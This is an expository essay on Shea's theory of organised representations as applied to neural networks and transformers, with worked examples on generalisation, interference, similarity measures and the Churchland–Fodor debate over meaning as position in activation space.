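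The codes in the look-up system are not organised, because they fail the second condition. Whether they represent the number of loaves by a single rule depends on the theory of content, but this affects only the third condition. A theory that ties content to the sensor alone would support the view that they do, because the sensor produces the codes by a single rule. Shea holds that content also depends on what the vehicles go on to cause, and he compares contents assigned one by one to a look-up table.

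Transformers contain both kinds of step. The embedding table is a look-up table, and the layers after it apply the same weights to whichever row comes out. Token numbers are therefore nominal, but the embeddings can be organised. However, it is difficult to show that they meet Shea's condition, which requires a property of the vehicles whose "similar values have similar causes and effects". Similar embeddings can have similar effects, but their immediate causes are arbitrary token numbers, and an engineer could edit one row without changing the rest. The best reply is that the similar causes occur during training. On Wang's account, two rows end up close because their tokens occurred in similar contexts, so similar embeddings do have similar causes, though not at the moment when the model reads a word.

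### Evidence for each condition

Researchers can test the first condition just by recording a layer's activation patterns for many inputs and computing the distances between them, and almost any layer will meet it.

Testing the second condition requires an intervention. Swapping complete patterns, as in the Colosseum example, is too coarse to distinguish a weighted sum from a look-up table. A better test is to move a pattern in small steps, through values that no input has produced, and record whether the output changes gradually and in the expected direction. The weighted sum passes this test, but a look-up table could pass only if it had an entry for every step. Another test is to change the mechanism itself and check whether the outputs for all the patterns shift together, as they do when the baker alters a weight.

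For the third condition, a researcher has to establish the contents without relying on the distances they are supposed to match. Otherwise she could choose contents to fit any arrangement of patterns. Shea restricts the candidates to conditions in the world that have a usable relation to the vehicles, such as a correlation. This may still leave more than one candidate. In his example, the firing rates of two neurons correlate with both the number of objects in view and their total surface area. A third neuron that adds the two rates could be computing the total number or the total area. Shea uses the task to narrow the choice further. An experimenter could also present a few large objects and then many small ones, to test whether the third neuron's firing rate follows number or area, and which of the two the animal's choices depend on.

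## Why similar patterns help a network compute and learn

These tests can show that a network's patterns are organised, but not why organised patterns are common. Shea attributes this to their usefulness. He lists three benefits that earlier writers had recognised and adds a fourth, the ability to compute with whole families of representations. He regards this ability as a deeper reason why representations often come in organised families.

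### Four benefits of organisation

One benefit is economy: the bees need one mechanism for all their dances instead of thirteen.

An organised system also extends to new cases. Suppose no bee found nectar exactly 400 metres away while the waggle dance was evolving. If a bee finds some there now and dances four waggles, the others will still fly the right distance. Shea stresses that this success is no accident, since the bees' mechanism converts any number of waggles into a distance.

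Organised systems also tolerate noise. If a neuron fires five times a second for each object in view, an animal choosing the larger of two groups, one of 8 objects and one of 12, compares rates of 40 and 60. An error of 5 in either rate doesn't change its choice. Errors could reverse a choice between 11 and 12 objects, but the animal would get only one object fewer. In an arbitrary code, the rate next to the one for 8 might stand for 2 or for 300, so a small error could lead the animal to choose a much smaller group.

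Shea adds a point about computation. Suppose one neuron fires at 20 for a group of 4 objects, a second fires at 35 for a group of 7, and a third adds their rates and fires at 55. On the same scale, 55 stands for 11 objects, which is the correct total. The circuit works for every pair of numbers within its range because 5*a* + 5*b* = 5(*a* + *b*). With an arbitrary code for the numbers from 1 to 10, the third neuron would need a look-up table with an entry for each of the 100 pairs.

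Shea calls a system's dispositions to move from some vehicles to others its processing structure. This structure can be described without mentioning content, as when a system takes in two firing rates and outputs their sum. It is useful for computing when its steps match steps between contents, in this case from two numbers to their total. A logic program can achieve this without organised representations, by responding to the form of the symbols when it moves from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". In an organised family, however, one physical operation on a graded property can be right for the whole range of contents. Shea's other examples include neurons that accumulate evidence until the total reaches a threshold and triggers a decision.

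The addition circuit needs more than a match between similar rates and similar numbers. Shea grants that the real relation between rate and number is unlikely to be completely linear, but treats it as linear for simplicity. If the rate rose with the logarithm of the number, similar rates would still represent similar numbers, but adding the rates would multiply the numbers, since log 4 + log 7 = log 28. The third neuron would represent 28 objects instead of 11. The fourth benefit therefore comes from the particular rule that maps rates to numbers, and the match between similarities is only one consequence of that rule. This is compatible with Shea's definition, which requires a systematic function, but similarity alone does not make a family useful for a given computation.

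The argument also needs a reason to expect that useful patterns will be common. Natural selection provides one for bees, but in an artificial network, training would have to favour organised patterns.

### Economy and noise in artificial layers

*From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016) compares two ways of coding pictures of cars. A local code might have one feature for a small yellow Ferrari and another for a big red Tesla. A distributed code could have three yes-or-no features, for colour, size and make, which distinguish eight kinds of car. Suppose a later unit has to estimate the cost of insurance, and each feature adds a fixed amount to a basic price. With the distributed code, the unit needs three weights and a constant. It can learn all four from a basic car and three others that each differ from it in one feature, and can then estimate the cost for the other four kinds without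 training on them. With the local code, it needs eight weights and has to see all eight kinds. With twenty features, the distributed code would need 21 numbers and the local code 1,048,576. The saving disappears if the cost follows no pattern, because every combination then needs its own number.

The tolerance to noise follows from the arithmetic of a layer. In Lopez-Paz's notation, slightly simplified, a layer turns the incoming pattern *h* into

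σ(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* contains the weights, *b* is a list of constants and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. When two patterns *h* and *h*′ enter the same layer, the constants cancel out, so the weighted sums differ by *W*(*h* − *h*′). ReLU can shrink the gap between two numbers but never widen it. The outputs therefore satisfy

distance between outputs ≤ *K* × distance between inputs,

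where *K* is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch any vector.

For the two-pixel network in the first section, *K* is about 2.62. Images A and B differ by one unit of brightness, so their hidden patterns can be at most 2.62 apart. The actual distance is 1.41. The output unit has weights 4 and 3, so it can multiply a difference between hidden patterns by at most 5, the length of its weight vector. At a distance of 1.41, the outputs for A and B could differ by up to 7.07, but they differ by 1.

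The bound limits how much noise can grow, but it becomes weak in deep networks because the constants multiply. If each of ten layers has a *K* of 2, a small error could grow by a factor of 1,024. The bound therefore allows steep transitions between neighbouring regions of activation space. It also does not guarantee that distant patterns produce different outputs, and those for images A and C produce the same one.

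### How learning spreads from one item to another

Similar patterns also help a network generalise during training. Hinton and colleagues observed that a person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with distributed patterns makes this generalisation automatically, because the weights it changes to store the fact about chimpanzees also act on the gorilla pattern. A network with one unit per animal would need an additional process to extend the fact to gorillas.

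A single learning step shows the effect in numbers. Suppose an output unit has to learn which things have hollow bones. Its score for an item is the dot product of its weights with the item's pattern, and all its weights start at zero. It receives the sparrow pattern (1, 0.9, 0.1) with a target of 1. The score is 0, so the error is 1. The standard learning rule adds to the weights

learning rate × error × pattern.

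With a learning rate of 0.5, the new weights are (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). The unit can now score items on which it has had no training:

| Item | Distributed pattern | Score after the step | Pattern with one unit per item | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (1, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Robin | (0.9, 1, 0) | 0.9 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Hammer | (0, 0.1, 1) | 0.095 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

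When the network uses distributed patterns, the robin's score rises almost as much as the sparrow's, while the hammer's barely changes. If each item has its own unit instead, neither the robin's score nor the hammer's rises.

The general rule takes one line to derive. Let *w* be the weights before the step, *h*<sub>*i*</sub> the pattern of the trained item and *h*<sub>*j*</sub> the pattern of any other item. The change in the other item's score is

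(*w* + rate × error × *h*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *h*<sub>*j*</sub> − *w* · *h*<sub>*j*</sub> = rate × error × (*h*<sub>*i*</sub> · *h*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Training a unit on one item changes its score for another in proportion to the dot product of the two items' activation patterns. If the weights start at zero, the unit's score for any item is a weighted sum of the dot products between that item's pattern and those of the trained items. Lopez-Paz describes the same form of prediction in kernel methods, which compare each new input with the stored training examples.

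The relevant measure of similarity is therefore the dot product, not distance. In the two-pixel network, training the output unit on image A would change the score for C more than the score for B, even though B is much closer to A.

When training changes every layer, the rule gains a second factor. The adjustment to a layer's weights combines the incoming pattern with a signal *s* that records how sensitive the final output is to each of the layer's units. For a small step, and leaving aside the constants *b*, each layer contributes

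rate × error × (*h*<sub>*i*</sub> · *h*<sub>*j*</sub>) × (*s*<sub>*i*</sub> · *s*<sub>*j*</sub>)

to the change in the other item's output. Two items with similar patterns at one layer will therefore have little influence on each other through it if the later layers respond to them in unrelated ways. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) derives a sum of such products for extremely wide networks, in which the vectors hardly change during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) interprets the total as a measure of similarity that is specific to the model: the larger it is, the more a lesson about one input changes the prediction for another. In networks of ordinary width, this measure can itself change as training proceeds, as *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) points out.

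The sparrow example works because its patterns were chosen to be suitably similar. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* acknowledges in its abstract that many early demonstrations had the same weakness, since the experimenters chose the patterns themselves. In the paper's experiment, a network learned its own patterns from a set of propositions about the concepts.

The reason training should produce suitable patterns is easiest to see in a network simple enough to solve exactly. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studied such a network, with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions. The network learned to predict the properties of living things, such as that a canary can fly. Starting from small random weights, it first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and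 finally individual species. It learned the broad distinctions first because they account for more of the variation in the properties.

Saxe and colleagues then worked out what happens when this network learns a new fact, such as that a pine has property *x*, by adjusting only the weights from the hidden layer to the new property. Once it has fully learned the fact, its score for any other item *j* is

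(*h*<sub>pine</sub> · *h*<sub>*j*</sub>) / (*h*<sub>pine</sub> · *h*<sub>pine</sub>).

The same dot-product rule applies here over many steps instead of one. Early in training, the hidden patterns are all similar, so the new fact spreads widely. Later in training, it spreads only to the pine's closer relatives. Children's generalisations also narrow with age, and the model reproduces this change without a separate mechanism.

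### Attention as a comparison

In all these networks, a layer processes one item at a time. Sparrow and robin get similar scores because the same weights act on both patterns, and no part of the network compares them. This fits Shea's description of mere organisation, in which the relation between members of a family "does not figure as such in the causal dynamics".

Attention does compare patterns. From the residual stream at each position, a transformer computes a vector known as a query and another known as a key, using a different set of weights for each. It then takes the dot product of the query *q* at one position with the key *k*<sub>*i*</sub> at each position it can draw on. A function called softmax turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

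share of position *i* = exp(*q* · *k*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*q* · *k*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Suppose a text mentions a robin and a hammer and later refers to "the bird". Let the query at "bird" be (2, 0), the key at "robin" (1, 0.2) and the key at "hammer" (0, 1). The query's dot products with the two keys are 2 and 0. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, "robin" gets a share of 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%, and "hammer" gets 12%. These shares determine how much information each word passes to the position of "bird". If the key at "robin" were (0.5, 0.2), its dot product with the query would fall to 1 and its share to 73%. Real models divide the dot products by a constant before taking exponentials, which this example leaves out.

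*Bound by semanticity* (Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) classes dot-product attention as a similarity function, along with the cosine. If this is right, attention involves more than organised patterns, because two patterns are present at once and how well they match has effects of its own.

Shea could reply that the query and the key belong to different families, since different weights produce them, and that a dot product, like the third neuron's sum, is a function of two inputs. But in the addition circuit, an extra 5 spikes a second from the first neuron raises the total by 5 whatever the second neuron is doing. In attention, the effect of a change in the key depends on the query, so the relation between the two vectors matters. For example, raising the second number in the key at "robin" would not change its dot product with the query (2, 0), but would greatly increase its dot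 product with the query (0, 2).

This is still not structural representation unless the match itself has content. In the example, a high dot product might represent that "bird" and "robin" refer to the same animal, which would misrepresent the story if the author meant two different birds. But an attention module might also use the match between two patterns without the match representing anything, and Shea's three categories do not obviously cover a relation that affects processing but has no content.

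### Interference and confusion

When a network learns something about one item, the learning rule also applies it to similar items, including those for which it is false. Hinton and colleagues note that this effect counts as generalisation among related items, but as interference when the task is to remember unrelated ones.

Their ape example can illustrate both effects. Suppose one unit is active for all apes, and the chimpanzee, gibbon and gorilla each have one unit of their own. An output unit starts with weights of zero and has a learning rate of 0.5. It learns first that chimpanzees like onions (a target of 1) and then that gibbons do not (a target of 0).

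| | Score for chimpanzee | Score for gibbon | Score for gorilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lesson on chimpanzees | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the lesson on gibbons | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The drop in the gorilla's score is reasonable, because liking onions now looks less typical of apes. The drop in the chimpanzee's score is an error, because the network has learned nothing new about chimpanzees. The error remains if the first lesson is never repeated. Alternating the two lessons corrects this error, and the scores settle at 1 for the chimpanzee, 0 for the gibbon and one third for the gorilla.

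Interference can also produce predictions that no training example supports. During training, the network that Saxe and colleagues studied temporarily predicted that a salmon can fly. As long as the canary and the salmon have nearly the same hidden pattern, the network has to give them nearly the same score for flying. If the patterns were identical, a score of 0.5 for both would minimise the squared error. The salmon's score falls only after the network has separated birds from fish.

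The dot-product rule also indicates how to prevent interference. If two patterns are at right angles, their dot product is zero, so training on one does not change the output unit's score for the other. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, applied this idea to whole tasks. Standard deep networks do well when training mixes several tasks and badly when one task follows another, whereas the opposite is true of people. Flesch and colleagues added a learning step that gave the units signalling the current task control over which hidden units take part. The two tasks then had patterns at right angles, and the network learned the second without forgetting the first. As Hinton and colleagues had already noted, such separation also removes automatic generalisation.

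An experiment therefore has to measure the benefit and the harm separately. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026), networks learn task A, then task B, then return to A. In both tasks, they match six plants to positions on a dial. The change in accuracy from the end of A to the start of B measures transfer, and the extent to which answers follow B's rule after the return to A measures interference.

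Similar patterns are also easier to confuse when a network processes several items at once. Nurisso and colleagues analyse this in an idealised model that treats two items as similar if they lie within a certain range of each other, and as completely dissimilar otherwise. The model receives two items and then a third, the probe. In the generalisation test, it has to choose the item closer to the probe. In the identification test, the probe is identical to one of the two items, and the model has to choose that item.

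Let *b* be the share of all possible items that lie within range of any given one. In the identification test, the wrong item is also within range with probability *b*, and the model then has to guess. Its chance of success is

1 − *b*/2.

In the generalisation test, the model chooses correctly if exactly one item is within range of the probe, which happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*), and guesses otherwise. Its chance of success is

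½ + *b*(1 − *b*).

With a range close to zero, the model identifies items perfectly but generalises no better than chance. When the range covers half the space, it succeeds 75% of the time at both identification and generalisation, and any wider range makes both results worse. Performance also falls as the number of items grows. With eight items and the same range, the chance of correct identification is about 25%.

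The conflict depends on limited precision, since a model that could measure even the faintest similarities exactly could do well on both tests. But Nurisso and colleagues found that a small ReLU network developed a limited range during training and closely matched the curves from a version of the theory in which similarity declines gradually. They report the same limits in an image network and in models that combine vision and language.

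The course notes *Learning useful representations* describe a theory that the brain has a slow learning system, which gradually adjusts its weights, and a fast one, which stores a separate trace of each event. The fast system builds its traces from distributed representations that the slow one has learned. If this is right, organisation and separation can work together in one system. Which of them helps in a given task depends on whether similar items call for similar responses.

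### Whether the benefit is only continuity

A sceptic could object that these benefits are trivial, because even an untrained network produces similar outputs for sufficiently similar patterns. Every layer described so far computes a continuous function, so a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in its output. Shea discusses a different objection, that a processing structure could compute almost anything if we could assign contents to it freely.

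The sceptic is right that continuity is automatic, but it only makes similar patterns produce similar outputs, without ensuring that those patterns have similar contents. In the bakery example, the timer with a weighted sum was just as continuous after someone rewired the sensor, yet it set a baking time of 28 minutes for four loaves. Continuity can even be a handicap. In the exclusive-or example from Rumelhart and colleagues, a hidden unit had to change which patterns were similar, and continuity does not guarantee that a network will find such a change.

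Networks that give the same outputs can still generalise differently from new learning if their representations are organised differently. For example, networks using either of the two codes for sparrow, robin and hammer can represent which items have feathers. With one unit per item, weights of (1, 1, 0) give the correct scores of 1, 1 and 0. With the distributed patterns, weights of about (0.553, 0.503, −0.050) give the same scores. Both networks are continuous, but when they learn that sparrows have hollow bones, the hollow-bones score for robins rises to 0.9 in the distributed network and stays at 0 in the other. Saxe and colleagues found that two networks trained from large random weights learned the same outputs for every item but had different similarities between their hidden patterns.

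A continuous function can also be arbitrarily steep. A layer with a *K* of 1,000 can give outputs that differ by 100 for patterns only 0.1 apart, so it could behave like a look-up table at the scale on which the patterns differ.

A network needs large weights to give very different outputs to similar patterns, which suggests why training might favour organised patterns. To give two patterns scores that differ by 1, an output unit needs a weight vector of length at least 10 if the patterns are 0.1 apart, but a length of 1 can be enough if they are 1 apart. A network with small weights therefore has to keep patterns apart when they need different outputs. Saxe and colleagues proved that if their linear network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, the task alone determines the dot products between its hidden patterns, and items with similar hidden patterns get similar outputs.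 Networks trained from small random weights came close to this solution, but those trained from large ones did not.

It is not obvious which case ordinary training resembles. In the usual recipe, given by Lopez-Paz, the initial weights between two layers of 1,000 units each are random numbers between about −0.055 and 0.055. Each weight is tiny, but the million weights together can stretch a pattern by a factor of about 2. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect organised patterns in networks that start with small enough weights, but it doesn't establish that ordinary training starts with weights that small.

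## Which similarity counts

The size of a network's weights also affects which of its patterns an observer will count as similar. An engineer can move hidden patterns further apart, without changing any output, by enlarging some weights and shrinking others. Anyone who claims that similar patterns carry similar contents therefore has to specify a measure of similarity. Philosophers encountered this problem in the 1990s, when they asked whether two networks with different units could represent the same thing.

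### Meaning as position in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of an activation pattern is its position in activation space. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) gives one of his early examples, a colour space in which each axis corresponds to a range of wavelengths. On his view, two patterns have the same content if they have the same value on every axis.

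Churchland also used a network that Garrison Cottrell had helped train on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 of scenes without faces. In its hidden layer, the patterns for faces occupied one region, divided into male and female parts, and each person had a smaller region within one of these parts. Patterns halfway between the average male and average female patterns belonged to faces of ambiguous gender.

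Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore attacked the proposal in their 1992 book *Holism*. A position is defined only relative to axes, and a network with three hidden units has no axes in common with one that has forty. Even two networks of the same size usually start from different random weights, so their units end up responding to different things. To match the axes, Churchland would have to show that a unit in one network represents the same property as a unit in the other, but his proposal was supposed to explain sameness of meaning in the first place. The same difficulty arises for people, who can share a thought even though no two brains are wired alike.

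In 1998 Churchland revised his account so that content depends on where patterns lie relative to one another. Take the average pattern for each category a network has learned, and join these points with lines. The result is a solid shape, possibly in many dimensions, and two networks represent their categories alike if their shapes match, whichever way they are turned. Churchland measured the match by comparing each line *AB* in one shape with the corresponding line *A*′*B*′ in the other:

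similarity = 1 − average of |*AB* − *A*′*B*′| / (*AB* + *A*′*B*′).

He relied for his evidence on a slightly different method, which Cottrell and Aarre Laakso had developed. They measured the distance between every pair of patterns within one network, did the same within the other, and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. Nobody has to match any units. Suppose that two networks have learned three colours:

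| Colour | Network with two hidden units | Network with three hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Orange | (1, 0) | (1, 3, 1) |
| Blue | (4, 3) | (1, 9, 7) |

Comparing distances solves the problem of mismatched axes, but there are several ways to compare them. In the first network, the distance from red to orange is 1, from red to blue 5, and from orange to blue 4.24. In the second, the same distances are 2, 10 and 8.49. Each is twice its counterpart, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Churchland's formula gives 0.67, because the difference in size lowers the score even though the shape is the same.

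When Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort five colours, the hidden-layer activation patterns formed similar clusters in different networks, with clusters for similar colours close together. Townsend repeated the exercise on a wider range of networks and tasks. His colour networks developed consistent arrangements that matched the way people judge colours. His face networks did not always develop the same arrangement, and the distances between faces did not always match how alike the faces look, so a network can apparently name faces without arranging them by resemblance.

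### The rejoinders

Laakso and Cottrell's method pairs the pattern for a colour in one network with the pattern for the same colour in the other, using the experimenter's knowledge of which input produced each pattern. A critic could object that pairing patterns by input already assumes sameness of content. Churchland thought that two shapes would generally fit together in only one way, so no common reference point would be needed. This fails for symmetrical shapes. In a local code, for example, every item lies √2 from every other, so the shape does not distinguish cat from dog.

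Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, objected more generally that similarity of content cannot replace sameness of content. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but it doesn't make the sentence true. Similarity also fails to carry over from words to sentences. "Cat" is close in meaning to "leopard" in a sentence about a leopard on a mat, since both are felines. "Leopard" is close in turn to part of a sentence about a destructive explosion, since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. But nothing in the sentence about the explosion resembles a cat. Behaviour can also depend on small differences. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very like one without, and much of perception serves to tell them apart.

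These arguments count against a theory that reduces content to similarity. They are weaker against Shea's account, which does not define content by similarity. Instead, a rule gives each vehicle a definite content, such as 400 metres for four waggles, and the similarity between contents follows from the rule. Another of Fodor and Lepore's points does apply to Shea. If two things are merely similar, "there is always a respect in which x and y are similar", and that respect can matter to what they cause. The distance between two activation patterns adds up all their differences, including any that the network ignores.

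Churchland kept to his approach in *Plato's Camera* (2012). According to *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, the book treats a layer's activation space as a map of similarities and differences, in which concepts are dense regions. *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (Simms 2004) had argued that an account of this type, based on a match between two sets of relations, gives content no causal role in cognition. One reason to take this objection seriously is that a layer usually produces one pattern at a time, so the distance between two patterns cannot affect the processing.

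The method of comparing distances remained in use after the dispute, and neuroscientists now use a version called representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can lead to incorrect inferences about mechanism. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* objects that the research literature contains many competing measures of similarity between neural codes but no agreement on what it means for two systems to be alike.

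### The same outputs at different distances

Distances between activation patterns can mislead. Consider a small network with two hidden units, each copying a different one of two inputs, and an output unit with weights (1, 1). Multiplying the weight into the second hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 stretches the second axis of the activation space tenfold but leaves the network's output unchanged.

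| Input | Original pattern | Output with weights (1, 1) | Stretched pattern | Output with weights (1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 10) | 2 |
| *c* | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |

The stretched network gives the same output as the original for every input. But the distance from *a* to *b* has grown from 1 to 10, while *a* and *c* are still 1 apart, so *b* and *c* are no longer equally close to *a*. The cosine similarity of *a* and *b* has also fallen, from 0.71 to 0.10.

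The trick also works in networks with non-linear units, because ReLU lets a positive factor through unchanged: ReLU(10*x*) = 10 × ReLU(*x*). Networks without non-linear functions allow much more. If the two layers of weights are *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub>, and *Q* is any matrix that has an inverse, then

(*W*<sub>2</sub>*Q*<sup>−1</sup>)(*QW*<sub>1</sub>) = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>.

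The first layer applies *Q* and the second undoes it, so the network computes the same function with different hidden patterns. A rotation preserves the distances between these patterns, but a *Q* that stretches or skews the space does not.

As the previous section reported, Saxe and colleagues found that this freedom disappears when their linear network solves its task with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Only one set of dot products between hidden patterns is then possible. In the example, the sum is 4 for the original network and 102.01 for the stretched one. The smallest possible sum is about 2.83, which a single hidden unit can achieve with incoming weights of 0.84 and an outgoing weight of 1.19. Its activity is 0.84 for *a* and 1.68 for both *b* and *c*. Since *b* and *c* require the same output, giving them different hidden patterns would increase the sum.

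Two networks with minimal weights can still have units that respond differently, because *Q* can be any rotation. Saxe and colleagues found that when pairs of networks were trained from small random weights, their individual units differed but the similarities between patterns were nearly identical. They also derived how hidden and output similarity are related in such a network. For example, if the distinction between animals and plants is three times as strong as another distinction in the hidden similarities, it is nine times as strong in the output similarities.

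Networks trained from large random weights can behave identically but differ in which activation patterns are similar, so an observer cannot infer these similarities from a network's behaviour alone. The proof covers linear networks, but results from Townsend's nonlinear face networks suggest the same conclusion.

### Distance by downstream effect

One remedy is to measure how far apart two patterns are by the difference they make to downstream processing. Let *F* be the function that computes the network's output from a hidden pattern *h*. Its Jacobian, *J*, is a table of sensitivities, with one row per output and one column per hidden unit. Each entry gives how fast that output changes as that unit's activity changes. If the pattern moves by a small step *v*, the output moves by about *Jv*. The squared length of this movement, where *g* is the chosen measure of distance between outputs,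 is

(*Jv*)<sup>T</sup> *g* (*Jv*) = *v*<sup>T</sup> (*J*<sup>T</sup> *g J*) *v*.

The matrix in the middle, *G* = *J*<sup>T</sup> *g J*, defines a new measure of length for steps in activation space. Mathematicians say that *J* pulls the output measure back into activation space. To measure a longer path, one adds up the lengths of its small steps, recalculating *J* at each step.

In the original network, *J* is (1, 1) and the step from *a* to *b* is (0, 1), so the output changes by 1. In the stretched network, *J* is (1, 0.1) and the step is (0, 10), so the output again changes by 1. The pulled-back distance from *a* to *b* is the same in both networks. The distance from *b* to *c* is zero in both, because moving between those patterns does not change the output.

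Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, use this measure, alongside others, to choose paths for steering a model's activations. They add a small term to it:

*G* = *J*<sup>T</sup> *g J* + *εI*,

where *I* is the identity matrix and *ε* is a small positive number. Without the extra term, almost every direction would have length zero. A model that divides its probability among eight answers has at most seven independent ways to change its output, whereas a layer of a language model has thousands of units. But *εI* measures raw distance, so it brings back some of the dependence on scale. With *ε* = 0.01, the distance from *a* to *b* is 1.005 in the original network and 1.41 in the stretched one.

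Someone also has to choose *g*. Suppose a model divides its probability between two answers, and the probability of one rises by nine percentage points. The Euclidean distance between the old and new probabilities is the same wherever the rise begins. The Hellinger distance, which Wurgaft and colleagues use, compares the square roots of the probabilities. It is 0.06 for a rise from 50% to 59% and 0.16 for a rise from 1% to 10%. Choosing *g* therefore still means deciding which similarity counts, but between outputs rather than hidden activations. This choice is easier to debate because people can say which differences between answers matter to them.

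A more serious difficulty is that defining similarity by effects makes the claim circular. If patterns with similar effects are similar by definition, then "similar patterns have similar effects" is true of every network, and Shea's second condition excludes nothing. The claim is informative only if researchers measure similarity independently of the outputs. They can then compare that measure with one based on the outputs.

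Wurgaft and colleagues made such a comparison in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden patterns for all questions with the same answer. They then fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. The first curve is a simple case of a representation manifold, a curve or surface along which the patterns for an ordered subject lie. The table gives the correlation between distances along the output curve and two kinds of distance between the hidden patterns.

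| Subject | Distance along the hidden curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight lines do worse because they cut across the curve, through parts of activation space where the model's patterns do not normally lie. The almost perfect correlations for letters and ages are to be expected unless the spacing is very uneven, because both curves pass through the same items in the same order. The months are more informative, since both curves form a loop and the correlation is still well short of 1. Distance along the hidden curve is also a sum of ordinary Euclidean lengths, and nothing in the task forces those to agree with the outputs, so any agreement depends on how training has arranged the patterns.

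A pulled-back measure also depends on which outputs it starts from. Differences between patterns that do not affect a model's answers about weekdays may affect its answers about the weather. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a measure that does not favour any one use. A single linear reading of a neural population, such as the weighted sum in one output unit, reveals only one projection of the patterns. The full set of distances between patterns captures what any linear reading could extract, provided that the researcher first rescales the axes to meet the paper's condition that the noise be equal in all directions.

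Rescaling by noise would remove the effect of the stretch in the example. If each hidden unit carries noise of 0.1 before the stretch, the distance between *a* and *b* is ten times the noise. Stretching multiplies both the distance and the noise by 10, so the ratio stays the same. This works well for brains, where firing rates fluctuate. But a trained artificial network normally gives the same pattern for the same input every time, so there may be no noise to provide the scale.

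### Why learning depends on raw distances

The stretched network behaves exactly like the original as long as its weights stay fixed, but further training makes their behaviour differ. Suppose a new output unit, with weights that start at zero, is trained to give *b* a score of 1 because *b* has some property. By the dot-product rule, its score for any other pattern is then that pattern's dot product with *b*, divided by the squared length of *b*.

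| | Score for *b* | Score for *a* | Score for *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stretched network | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The original network extends the new fact about *b* fully to *c* and by half to *a*. The stretched network does not extend it to either. The pulled-back distances were identical in the two networks, so they could not have been used to predict this difference.

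Which similarity counts therefore depends on the question. Only differences that reach the later layers affect what a network does with its present weights, but the raw activity values also matter to what it will do after more training. Shea's claim is about processing with the present weights, because he defines a processing structure by the transitions between vehicles, and a change in the weights is not such a transition. But generalisation from new lessons, one of the main reasons to expect organised patterns in trained networks, concerns what happens after more training.

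### The liberality objection

Settling the measure of similarity leaves open how vehicles acquire their contents. The addition circuit from the previous section turns rates of 20 and 35 into 55, and it adds numbers of objects because every five spikes stand for one object. If someone decided instead that the number represented doubles with every five spikes, the rates would stand for 16, 128 and 2,048, and the same circuit would multiply. With a sufficiently contrived assignment of contents, it could compute almost anything. According to what Shea calls the liberality objection, calling a processing structure "useful for computation" then tells us nothing about it, because the description excludes no case.

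Shea points out that other theories face the same trouble. Given enough vehicles, one can always pair them with things in the world in a way that preserves any chosen relation. Philosophers of computation have worried that a wall or a bucket of water could count as running any program, so they have added constraints based on causes, functions or mechanisms. He thinks a similar response is available here.

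Shea also appeals to scientific practice. Neuroscientists routinely describe the operations that a type of circuit is suited to, and some classify brain areas by these operations instead of by subject matter such as faces or objects. A hexagonal code that researchers first described in spatial navigation also seems to represent more abstract properties. This is good evidence that the idea is fruitful, but it does not explain what is wrong with the contrived assignments, so Shea offers three ingredients of a theory to explain it.

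The first is that the processing structure must be a real feature of the system's causes and effects, which is why he requires similar vehicles to have similar causes and effects. In the stretched network, the output unit responds to the first activity plus a tenth of the second activity, so this sum, rather than the raw distance between patterns, is a real feature of the processing.

The second ingredient is a relation between the vehicles and the world that the system can exploit. Shea names two such relations. One is a correlation, as when a neuron fires faster the more objects are in view. The other is a correspondence between relations among vehicles and relations among things. The doubling scheme fails this test if the firing rate in fact rises steadily with the number of objects. The bakery timer with the rewired sensor also fails it, because the timer had the right kind of processing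 but was wrongly connected to the loaves. Requiring such a relation also removes the threat of circularity. Defining similarity by downstream effect makes it trivial that similar vehicles have similar effects, but it is not trivial that the property responsible for those effects also tracks something in the world.

For the third, one works out which functions the physical step could carry out on the candidate contents at input and output. In the addition circuit, the rates may correlate with surface area as well as number, and the step to the third neuron is suited to adding either. The addition also explains why the third neuron's rate correlates with the total.

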